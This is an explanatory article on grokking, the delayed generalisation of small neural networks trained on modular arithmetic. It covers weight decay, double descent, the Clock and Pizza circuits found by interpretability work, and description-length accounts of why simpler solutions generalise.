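# Grokking: delayed generalisation as a move to a simpler solution

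## What is grokking, and how does it differ from ordinary learning?

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples almost perfectly, keeps failing on examples outside the training set for a long time afterwards, and then starts to answer those correctly too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Grokking*, using a verb from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* that roughly means to understand something thoroughly. Although the networks were tiny and the tasks were arithmetic puzzles, the result drew attention because training looked finished long before the improvement came. Accuracy was at its ceiling on the training set and near chance on new examples, so an engineer watching both numbers would have had little reason to continue.

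### Training, testing and overfitting

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using a set of examples with known answers, called the training set. Researchers hold back other examples, called the test set (or "validation set" in many papers), and use them only to check how the network performs on examples it was not trained on. A network generalises if it performs well on the test set.

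Grokking is hard to understand without distinguishing two measures of performance, accuracy and loss. Accuracy is the share of examples that the network answers correctly. Loss is the continuous measure of error that training is designed to reduce. A network with 97 possible answers assigns a probability to each, and its loss on one example is usually the negative natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability. A probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. Accuracy is the same in both cases because the correct answer has the highest probability. Training lowers the average loss in many small steps, each using a batch of examples. One full pass through the training set is called an epoch.

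A good score on the training set is weak evidence of generalisation, because deep networks can typically fit every training example, as the open textbook Dive into Deep Learning points out in its chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning*. A network that does much better on the training set than on the test set is overfitting. The book's *Weight Decay* chapter gives a small example, in which a linear model with 200 weights is trained on 300 examples whose answers contain random noise. Loss on held-out examples reaches its minimum of 0.8 to 1.0 after two or three epochs, then rises to between 1.1 and 1.8 by epoch 50. A model that always predicts the same number would score 1.5. Training loss meanwhile falls to 0.2 or 0.3 and does not show when it would be best to stop training.

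Measures against overfitting go by the name of regularisation. Early stopping simply ends training once the held-out loss stops improving. Weight decay acts on the weights themselves, shrinking each of them a little at every step before the usual correction from the data:

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. The weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures the overall size of the weights. For plain gradient descent, the rule above is the same as adding a penalty on the squared norm to the loss.

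The textbook gives the example of a model that combines the readings of two thermometers placed side by side. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as weights of 501 and −499 as long as the thermometers agree. If the first thermometer reads 0.1 degrees too high, the output shifts by 0.1 with the small weights and by about 50 with the large ones. The squared norms are 2 and 500,002, so even a weak penalty on the squared norm favours the small weights. In the 200-weight example, weight decay kept the final held-out loss between 0.75 and 1.05. This is barely better than stopping a run without weight decay at its best epoch, but it removes the need to know when to stop.

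### A table with blanks

Modular arithmetic is arithmetic with remainders. Adding modulo 5 means adding the numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 5, so 3 + 4 gives 2. Clock faces work the same way with 12 in place of 5. The table below shows addition modulo 5, with eight of its 25 entries missing.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | ? | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 |
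| **2** | 2 | ? | 4 | 0 | ? |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | ? | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 |

A learner that stores the 17 visible entries one by one can reproduce them all but has no basis for filling in the blanks. This is a memorising solution, which fits the training examples but does poorly on held-out ones. A generalising solution applies the rule, so it gets the held-out examples right too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) draws the same contrast between a lookup table and a rule. It adds that such tables make clean experiments because the test set is the rest of the same table, so a different source of test examples cannot explain a network's failure.

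Power and colleagues gave the network each number as a separate abstract symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 3 lies between 2 and 4. This makes the puzzle harder than it looks on the page, as a table of unfamiliar letters would be for a person.

### The founding experiment

The best-known run used division modulo 97. Dividing $x$ by $y$ here means finding the number that gives $x$ when multiplied by $y$. For example, 3 divided by 2 modulo 5 is 4, because 4 × 2 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Since $y$ cannot be zero, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. Power and colleagues drew half of them at random for training and held back the rest. The network was a two-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind today's language models. It had about 400,000 parameters, or more than 80 for each training equation.

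Training accuracy came close to 100% within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy showed very little sign of generalisation before step 100,000 and was near-perfect only close to step 1,000,000. At the paper's usual batch size of 512, a million steps is roughly 100,000 passes over the same 4,656 equations.

For this headline run, the team switched off weight decay and raised the limit to a million steps to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Most of the paper's other experiments used weight decay and a limit of 100,000 steps. Weight decay therefore can't explain the most famous example of grokking, and researchers have since proposed several mechanisms that don't require it. But the need for weight decay seems to vary with the set-up. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) found that both regularisation and limited data were necessary for grokking in its one-layer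 transformers.

The final network's success does not appear to be luck, because it fills in thousands of missing entries almost without error, while random guessing would get about 1% right. In some networks trained on modular addition, the output weights arranged the numbers in a circle, which was an early hint of the algorithm the network had learned.

### Less data, longer delay

The length of the delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. Power and colleagues measured this on $S_5$, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects, where the "product" of two reorderings means doing one after the other. With 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. At that rate, five such cuts in a row would multiply the time by five to eight. The time needed to fit the training set,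 however, stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to get shorter as the data shrank.

Within a range of dataset sizes, training on less data delayed generalisation on these tasks but left the final test accuracy at 100%, whereas scarce data usually makes the final network worse. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together, and there was little or no grokking. Long delays were typical of training sets close to the smallest from which the network generalised within the step limit.

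More recent measurements also find a steep dependence on data. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted the timing of the transition in simple feed-forward networks on modular arithmetic, and got exponents of −2.04 for the amount of data and −0.27 for the size of the network. On those figures, halving the data makes the transition come about four times later, while halving the network's size delays it by only a fifth or so. (A power law of this kind is a different curve from the exponential growth that Power and colleagues saw, and it is not obvious that either form holds outside the range in which its authors measured it.)

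On $S_5$, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the networks needed to generalise, compared with most of the alternatives Power and colleagues tried. These included dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), several kinds of added noise, and different step sizes and batch sizes. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values, instead of towards zero, also helped, but less. The team concluded that small weights suit these tasks and that this explains only part of the benefit. The networks also generalised to some extent without weight decay or noise, provided the training set covered a large share of the table.

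The amount of data needed also depended on the operation. Operations that give the same answer when $x$ and $y$ are swapped, such as $x + y$, tended to need less data than similar operations that do not, such as $x - y$. Division and subtraction needed about the same amount, which makes sense because the nonzero numbers modulo a prime are all powers of a single number, so dividing them amounts to subtracting exponents. The two tasks are therefore similar for a network that receives only abstract symbols. Networks also learned a mixed operation that divides if $y$ is odd and subtracts if it is even.

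On other operations, networks did not generalise within the 100,000 steps of training. With $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, they only memorised the training examples, even when given as much as 95% of the table. The headline run on division would also have looked like a failure at 100,000 steps, though the comparison is loose because that run had no weight decay and half the data. The curves from a run that ends before generalisation cannot show whether the network would have generalised later or never.

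In another experiment, the team replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with wrong ones taken from other equations. Every network still reached 100% training accuracy, including on the wrong answers, and up to about 1,000 wrong answers did little harm to generalisation. The networks have far more capacity than they need to memorise the whole training set, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why they learn the rule.

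### Ordinary curves, early stopping and double descent

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that test performance closely follows training performance in most large-scale training. The two curves rise and flatten together. When a model overfits, test performance gets worse while training performance keeps improving, and the textbook response is to stop training.

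Stopping training when the held-out loss begins to rise would have ended the headline run at around step 100. Its test loss kept rising until about step 100,000 and then fell. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that early stopping may miss a better solution, but doubt that this matters much in practice, because the clear cases of grokking come mostly from small algorithmic datasets and the effect weakens as the data grows.

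Double descent is an earlier example of test loss falling a second time. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers of increasing size on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after giving 15% of the training images a wrong label. As the models grew, test error fell, rose to a peak at the size where a model can only just fit the training set, and fell again. Their intuition is that at this size there is effectively one way to fit the data, and forcing the model to fit the wrong labels ruins its predictions everywhere else. A larger model has many ways to fit the same data, and training finds one that fits the wrong labels with less damage to its other predictions.

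The same shape can appear during a single training run. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) shows that the test error of a five-layer image network trained with 20% of the labels scrambled goes down, up, and down again. Nakkiran and colleagues connect the two versions through effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error. Bigger models and longer training both raise this number, and test error peaks where it roughly equals the number of examples available. On this view, early stopping helps only in a fairly narrow band around the peak. Wrong labels make the effect much stronger, and on CIFAR-10 with clean labels the peak shrinks to a plateau.

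Researchers disagree about whether grokking is the same thing as double descent. Power and colleagues thought it might be distinct because, in some of their experiments, the second descent in test loss began tens of thousands of epochs after the training loss had become very small, whereas in double descent the peak comes around when the model first fits its training data. Also, their test accuracy, unlike their test loss, never got worse.

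The point about accuracy has not held up well. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, repeated the division experiment and plotted accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which makes changes near zero easier to see. They found a small early bump. The network quickly learns that zero divided by anything is zero, which covers about 1% of the table and lifts test accuracy above chance. As the network starts to memorise, its accuracy on the remaining equations drops below chance. This is probably because each nonzero answer occurs only once in any row or column of a division table, so an answer the network has memorised for one equation is wrong for every other equation in the same row or column. The bump is also visible in the original plot, though the 2022 paper does not mention it.

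Davies and colleagues treat both phenomena as one. In their model, a network learns several patterns at different speeds: quick heuristics that generalise, a somewhat slower pattern that overfits, and a slow pattern that generalises and eventually dominates because training favours it. Changing only how many examples the heuristics and the slow pattern can ultimately get right turns a double-descent curve into a grokking curve. They also found that grokking can occur across model sizes, with larger networks generalising where somewhat smaller ones only memorise. The model is useful for describing both curves together, but it explains little because it assumes the learning speeds and the final preference, which a theory of grokking has to account for. The two phenomena also still differ in timing, since double descent concerns what happens around the point where a model first fits its data,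 and grokking concerns what happens long afterwards.

### How sudden is it?

Plots of grokking usually show test accuracy staying flat and then rising abruptly. The rise looks abrupt partly because the horizontal axis is normally logarithmic, so each equal stretch covers ten times as many steps as the one before. On such an axis running from step 1 to step 1,000,000, the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 takes up only the last sixth of the plot, though it makes up nine tenths of the run. On a linear axis, the headline result would show training accuracy jumping to the top at the extreme left edge, while test accuracy would stay low for about the first tenth of the run and then improve, possibly gradually over much of the remaining time. The delay would still be there, since test accuracy takes roughly a thousand times as many steps to rise as training accuracy.

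Accuracy also exaggerates the jump. In Zhao's example, the probability a network gives to the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example. If a wrong answer is still slightly more probable each time, accuracy stays at zero, then jumps once the correct answer becomes the most probable. Google PAIR, a research group that publishes interactive explainers, trained a small model that had to learn to ignore distracting digits in its input. Its test loss dropped sharply, even though most of its weights moved smoothly from the old solution to the new one.

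Grokking is often sudden, but it is better defined by its lateness. It is a rise in test accuracy that comes long after training accuracy has reached, or nearly reached, 100%. Researchers measure the delay in slightly different ways. Zhao divides the time at which test accuracy passes a threshold by the time at which training accuracy passes the same threshold. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) counts the epochs between 99% training accuracy and 98% test accuracy. It treats a gap of zero as no grokking, and counts a model size as grokking consistently only if the gap is positive in all ten runs. Moving a threshold from 95% to 99% can change the measured delay, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

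The shape of the curve is also not enough to determine why generalisation was delayed. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) points out that reaching high training accuracy, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are distinct events, and that the gaps between these events can have different causes even when the curves look similar.

### The simplification proposal

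A leading proposal is that grokking is a move from one solution to a simpler one. Many settings of the weights fit the training set. On this view, training first reaches a setting that memorises the examples, and the delay is the time it then takes to reach another that fits them equally well but is simpler, and therefore generalises. Proponents disagree about what "simpler" means; candidates include a smaller weight norm, a shorter description and a more orderly internal representation. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) favours the last, and hypothesises that generalisation in transformers coincides with "compression-like simplification of internal representations".

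The idea goes back to the founding paper, in which Power and colleagues conjectured that noise in the training steps might drive the network towards "flatter/simpler solutions". In a flat solution, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. As a preliminary check, they trained a set of networks on $S_5$ for a fixed number of steps, after which about half had generalised. Test accuracy and sharpness, the opposite of flatness, had a rank correlation of −0.80, so the networks that generalised tended to have found flatter solutions. This fits the conjecture, but the check covered only one task, and a correlation measured after training cannot show whether flatness causes generalisation or only accompanies it.

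The phrase "fits the same examples equally well" is true of accuracy but usually not of loss. Once training accuracy reaches 100%, the probability on the correct answers can still climb from 0.9 to 0.9999, which cuts the training loss about a thousandfold, from 0.105 to 0.0001, without changing a single answer. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss during the plateau, even without weight decay. With weight decay, the training loss can also rise. In Google PAIR's example, it rose slightly just before the network generalised, as training traded a little fit for smaller weights.

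## What has the network learned once it generalises?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's internals to find the procedure it carries out. In small networks, researchers can read this procedure from the weights. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues examined a one-layer transformer they had trained to add modulo 113, using weight decay and 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted its training pairs early on and generalised to the rest after roughly 10,000 epochs. They found that it had learned to treat addition as rotation.

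### Addition as rotation

The trained network places numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by rotating around it. The steps are easier to follow with a modulus of 7 than with 113. For example, 5 + 4 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

With seven numbers on the circle, neighbours are 360/7 degrees apart, or about 51.4. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. A full turn leads back to the same position, so taking the remainder needs no extra step.

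The network holds each angle as a pair of coordinates. Its first layer, the embedding, turns every number into a list of values, and these contain the cosine and sine of the number's angle. The angle of $a$ is $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$, $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is the frequency, meaning the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on goes round the circle before it returns to 0. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the coordinates of the summed angle:

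$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For 5 and 4 at frequency 1, the first line gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and the second gives 0.97, which are the coordinates of 2.

The last step compares this point with every possible answer $c$. Each answer gets a score, called a logit, of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ and $a+b$ are at the same place on the circle. This score is a weighted sum of the point's two coordinates, so one layer of weights can compute it.

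At frequency 1, the right answer has a score of 1, and its neighbours on the circle, the numbers 1 and 3, each score 0.62. A lead of 0.38 is enough to get the answer right, but if these scores were the final logits, the network would give the right answer a probability of only 31%. The network raises this probability by running the same calculation at several frequencies and adding the scores. At frequency 2, the numbers go round the circle twice, so each step is 102.9 degrees and different numbers become neighbours.

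| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| **1 and 3** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **0 and 4** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| **5 and 6** | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

All three waves peak at the right answer, so they reinforce each other. At every wrong answer where one wave is high, the others are low. Using three waves instead of one raises the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 3.5 and its probability from 31% to 85%. A single frequency could match that lead only with scores about nine times as large, which would take larger weights. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) give this as the reason networks trained with weight decay use several frequencies, in the Google PAIR explainer *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*

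Modulo 113, one frequency does much worse at separating the right answer from wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves gives it a total of about 0.008, compared with 2 for the right answer. There are 56 distinct frequencies for this modulus, because $k$ and $113-k$ produce the same cosine wave, and the network used five of them. A recipe with only one frequency would be shorter and still correct on every pair. So if training does move towards simpler solutions, it doesn't go all the way to the fewest frequencies that work.

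### Evidence from inside the network

Nanda and colleagues found the waves with a Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of values as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. Random-looking values produce a mixture of all frequencies. In the trained embedding, only six of the 56 frequencies had appreciable strength. Later parts of the network made significant use of five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the team called the key frequencies.

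The same five key frequencies appeared in the weights that produce the network's output. The network has 512 neurons between its embedding and its output, each of which adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. A matrix of weights turns the neurons' activity into 113 logits. This matrix could in principle respond to 113 independent patterns of activity, but it responded to only about ten (it had a rank of roughly 10), which were a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The part of the matrix that these ten patterns didn't account for was less than 0.55% of its size.

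The signals that the matrix picked up from the neurons also had the right form. Multiples of $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ accounted for 93% to 98% of their variance. At the output, a sum of five cosine waves, each with a fitted strength, accounted for 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.4 million logits (one for each combination of two inputs and a possible answer).

A close fit doesn't prove that the network relies on the waves, so the team also removed parts of the computation, a method called ablation, and measured how the loss changed. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the key frequencies, which by the paper's count means 95% of the frequencies, lowered the loss by 70%, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000007. The absolute improvement is very small because the network was already almost perfect, but it means the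 deleted parts were slightly harmful. When the team instead removed the ten cosine and sine patterns from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

The multiplication in the trigonometric identities is harder to explain, because a network mostly adds. A transformer can multiply through attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in the input. Attention takes a weighted average of the two numbers' embeddings, and the weights also depend on the numbers, so the result contains products. Two of the network's four attention units formed products this way, each at a single frequency, while the other two only amplified the embedding. The neurons presumably form the products at the remaining three frequencies. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' activity contained the right products,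 but did not explain how the neurons made them.

Every network that generalised with weight decay learned some version of the method, including two-layer networks and ones trained with moduli of 53 and 109. Four more networks with different random starts used three or four frequencies each, in different combinations. However, a network trained on 80% of the table used only two frequencies, and the cosine formula explained just 64% of the variance in its logits. Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay spread their embeddings over many more frequencies.

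Networks trained on 60% or more of the table generalised with no delay, and they learned the rotation method too. Grokking on this task therefore seems to end in the same kind of solution that ordinary training reaches when data is plentiful.

### Three phases of training

Once the final method is known, researchers can measure how much of it was in place in each saved copy of the network from earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues did this with two quantities.

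Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the rotation method improves, regardless of what else the network has stored. Excluded loss, measured on the training examples, is the loss when the key frequencies are removed and everything else remains. A memorised table has no regular pattern, so it should be spread thinly over all frequencies and lose little when the five key ones are removed. A low excluded loss therefore suggests that the network is using memorised answers. If excluded loss rises while ordinary training loss stays low, the network's correct answers on the training set have come to depend on rotation.

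The main run fell into three phases. (A circuit here is a part of the network's computation that carries out one identifiable method of producing answers.)

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat and high | rises | starts to fall |
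| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

The usual training curves barely change during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, but the network gradually replaces one way of getting its training answers with another while staying accurate on them. The sum of the squared weights falls during this phase and falls faster during cleanup, so the team attributed both phases to weight decay. In all five runs with this set-up, memorisation was complete by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of the other two phases varied.

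Test accuracy jumps during cleanup because the logits are a sum of everything the network computes. Suppose that, on a held-out pair, the rotation circuit gives the right answer a lead of 3.5, but leftovers from memorisation add 6 to the score of some wrong answer, so the network gets the pair wrong. If weight decay shrinks the leftovers to 3, the network gets it right, although the rotation circuit hasn't changed. On training pairs the memorised scores favour the right answer, so they don't lower accuracy there. This account also fits another of the team's findings, that when they kept only the key frequencies in the logits, the network became accurate on held-out pairs earlier than it did in normal use.

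By these measures, most of the change that makes grokking possible is gradual. The circuit grows over thousands of epochs, and test performance improves suddenly when memorised scores no longer outweigh the circuit's output. In Pearce and colleagues' network, test loss likewise dropped sharply when weight decay removed the last weights connected to the distracting digits.

I would not want to overstate how cleanly the phases separate, though.

 

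The restricted loss also bends at about the moment grokking begins, so the circuit was probably still improving while the leftovers disappeared. Both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so they are better for explaining a jump afterwards than for predicting one. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when a jump would come.

The order of events also depends on the set-up. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler network, without attention, on 75% of the addition table modulo 23. Memorisation again came first, followed by two stages of generalisation. In the first, test loss dropped sharply and weight decay was already removing the weaker frequencies from each neuron, but the weight norm was still growing. Weight decay became dominant only from about step 10,000,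 and slowly brought test accuracy close to perfect.

### Clocks and pizzas

The network can combine the two angles in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the method described above "Clock". In this method, the network multiplies coordinates to add the angles. They found a second method, "Pizza", in similar transformers trained to add modulo 59. Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points, which requires only addition.

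The midpoint of two points on a circle lies in the direction of their average angle, or directly opposite. Modulo 7, 5 and 4 add up to 2, and their midpoint is at 231.4 degrees. The numbers 0 and 2 also add up to 2, and their midpoint is at 51.4 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on this line, and every other answer has its own line through the centre, so the disc divides into slices like a pizza. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer's angle, 102.9 degrees, from either side, because twice 231.4 is 102.9 plus a full turn.

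Neurons that replace negative values with zero can double an angle fairly easily. Two of them together can produce an absolute value, and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. Trained networks use a more accurate version, which *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes for Pizza networks. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction and pushes the output towards twice that angle. The neurons' directions are spread evenly round the circle, so their contributions add up like thin rectangles under a curve. The total area is $\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$, the same wave that the Clock computes. The interpretation also held in 150 further transformers. Few neurons are strictly necessary. When Pearce and colleagues gave a network the circle coordinates in advance, it learned to add modulo 67 perfectly with five neurons.

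The Pizza method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. Midpoints of numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle fall close to the centre, where the slices meet and are hard to tell apart. The midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 of the way from the centre to the edge, while that of 6 and 3, which have the same sum modulo 7, is only 0.22 of the way. This distance scales the logits:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } |\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

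Using several frequencies compensates for this weakness, because two numbers on opposite sides of one circle are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a Clock network with three circles.

The extra factor also lets us tell the two methods apart from a network's outputs. In a Pizza network, the logit of the correct answer depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale where 0 means the distance determines the logit and 1 means it has no effect. A network with constant attention scored 0.17, and one with normal attention scored 0.85. For individual circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about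 75%.

Mixing constant and normal attention in different proportions moved networks from one method to the other, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. A higher proportion of normal attention favoured the Clock, and wider networks needed a higher proportion before they switched. This makes sense if attention supplies the multiplication and the neurons supply the absolute values. Both methods reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, so networks with the same training data and test score can still learn different generalising solutions, at least at this level of detail.

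### One method or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

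This works because 91 is 7 times 13. A prime such as 113 has no such factors, but each frequency still gives a rough shortlist. In the table for 5 + 4 above, the positive scores at frequency 1 belong to 1, 2 and 3. At frequency 2 they belong to 2, 5 and 6, and at frequency 3 to 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 is on all three lists. A coset is a set of numbers with the same remainder, and McCracken and colleagues call such shortlists approximate cosets. They proved that neurons of the kind found in these networks are active only on approximate cosets or combinations of them.

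The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If a network adds up $m$ waves of equal strength at random frequencies, the correct answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where $n$ is the modulus. With $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, four frequencies are enough, which is close to the three to five that Nanda's team found. For a modulus ten times as large, the formula asks for six. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. In further support, the team replaced neurons with pure waves in many networks without reducing their accuracy. With a modulus of 66, which does have factors, networks preferred frequencies that gave exact cosets.

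The one clear exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which used every available frequency, about $n/2$. Adding either an embedding or a second layer reduced the number to a handful, and the authors do not know why. Both kinds of network solve the task, so generalising does not require a small number of frequencies.

The unification shows that the Clock and the Pizza fit the same abstract algorithm, but it does not show that they carry out the same steps. An abstract algorithm in this sense is a template, and this one covers both methods because it allows for both multiplying and averaging. It still predicts the number of frequencies and rules out solutions that are not built from waves.

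Several of the same researchers later made the stronger claim that the Clock, as Zhong's team described it, does not arise in practice. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined the signals entering the neurons across hundreds of trained networks, and in the original Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong's team had released. If the Clock network had already added the angles, these signals should form a circle. In both released networks they formed a filled disc, as averaging would produce.

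Most of the earlier evidence for rotation still holds, because both methods end with the same waves in $a+b$. Only the multiplication step is in dispute, and the two attention units that formed products in the network trained modulo 113 suggest that it may still happen in some networks. The newer networks trained on 90% of the table, where generalisation usually comes with little or no delay, so they are evidence about generalising solutions as a whole, not specifically about those that networks reach by grokking.

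It is less clear how many networks fit any of these descriptions, and the well-understood cases are a selected group. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But in the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for future work. Some of these networks may still use waves, since the test requires a single frequency in each of the embedding's main directions and would reject a mixture.

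The existence of a neat solution does not explain why training finds it. He et al. describe a competition between frequencies within each neuron. The neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency, and the one that starts strongest and best aligned between the input and output weights grows fastest, until it dominates. However, their analysis describes the weights as a sum of waves from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this presupposes the link between waves and modular addition, and tries instead to derive the dominant frequencies from the statistics of the training data.

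## Why should a simpler solution to the same data generalise better?

The addition table modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. If a network is trained on 3,830 of them, 8,939 remain, and each could be filled with any of 113 numbers. So $113^{8939}$ different completed tables agree with every training example. One is the correct addition table. Another is wrong only at 7 + 7, assuming that sum isn't in the training set. Nearly all the others have random-looking numbers in the remaining entries. All of these tables have the same training accuracy, so choosing between them requires some other criterion.

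Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. To draw a conclusion about test accuracy from this advice, we need a way to measure simplicity and a reason why simplicity, measured that way, should matter for examples outside the training set. The best-developed measure is the length of a description.

### Simplicity as a short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two strings of $N$ digits. If every digit is a 1, the string can be produced by the program "print '1' $N$ times", which barely gets longer as $N$ grows. If the digits are random, the shortest program has to contain the whole string because there is no pattern to shorten it. Similarly, the Kolmogorov complexity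 of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, because this would require knowing which candidate programs eventually stop, but the length of any program that produces the object or computes the function is an upper limit.

Jorma Rissanen turned this idea into a rule for choosing models in 1978. His minimum description length principle is to pick the model $M$ that minimises

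$$C(M) + H(D \mid M)$$

where $C(M)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the model and $H(D \mid M)$ is the number still needed to write down the data $D$ once the model is known. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain the sum as a message. Alice and Bob both have the list of questions, and Alice wants to send Bob the answers. She first sends a model, then the extra information Bob needs to recover the answers from its predictions. If the model gives an answer a probability of $p$, this extra information costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. The second part of the message is therefore the total training loss in different units.

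A lookup table doesn't shorten the message, because it empties the second part by moving all the answers into the first. Picking out one of 113 answers takes $\log_2 113 = 6.82$ bits, so a table for 3,830 training pairs takes about 26,100 bits, the same number Alice would need to send the answers with no model at all. Every new training pair adds 6.82 bits.

A rule's length stays the same however many pairs it covers. In Python, `lambda a,b:(a+b)%113` takes 20 characters, or 160 bits at eight bits per character. Even if we allow 500 bits, in case we use a language that needs a longer program, the rule is shorter than the table once there are at least 74 training pairs. For all 12,769 pairs, the table would need about 87,100 bits.

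The principle also works when the data contains errors. If 100 of the training answers are wrong, Alice can send the rule and a list of exceptions. Each exception takes about 12 bits to identify the pair and 7 to give the answer, so the whole message is around 2,400 bits, still far less than the table. The shortest message here keeps the old rule and stores the wrong answers separately instead of fitting them into a new rule.

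### From description length to test error

So far this is an argument about saving space. The link to test error comes from probability.

Suppose someone writes down a rule before seeing any training data, and the rule is wrong on 10% of the table. The chance that it gets 3,830 randomly chosen pairs right is roughly $0.9^{3830}$, or about 1 in $10^{175}$. A rule fixed in advance is therefore very unlikely to fit the training data perfectly and do badly elsewhere. But if the rule is chosen after seeing the answers, and there are enough candidates, some will fit by luck. A learner that can store any table has a candidate for every possible set of answers.

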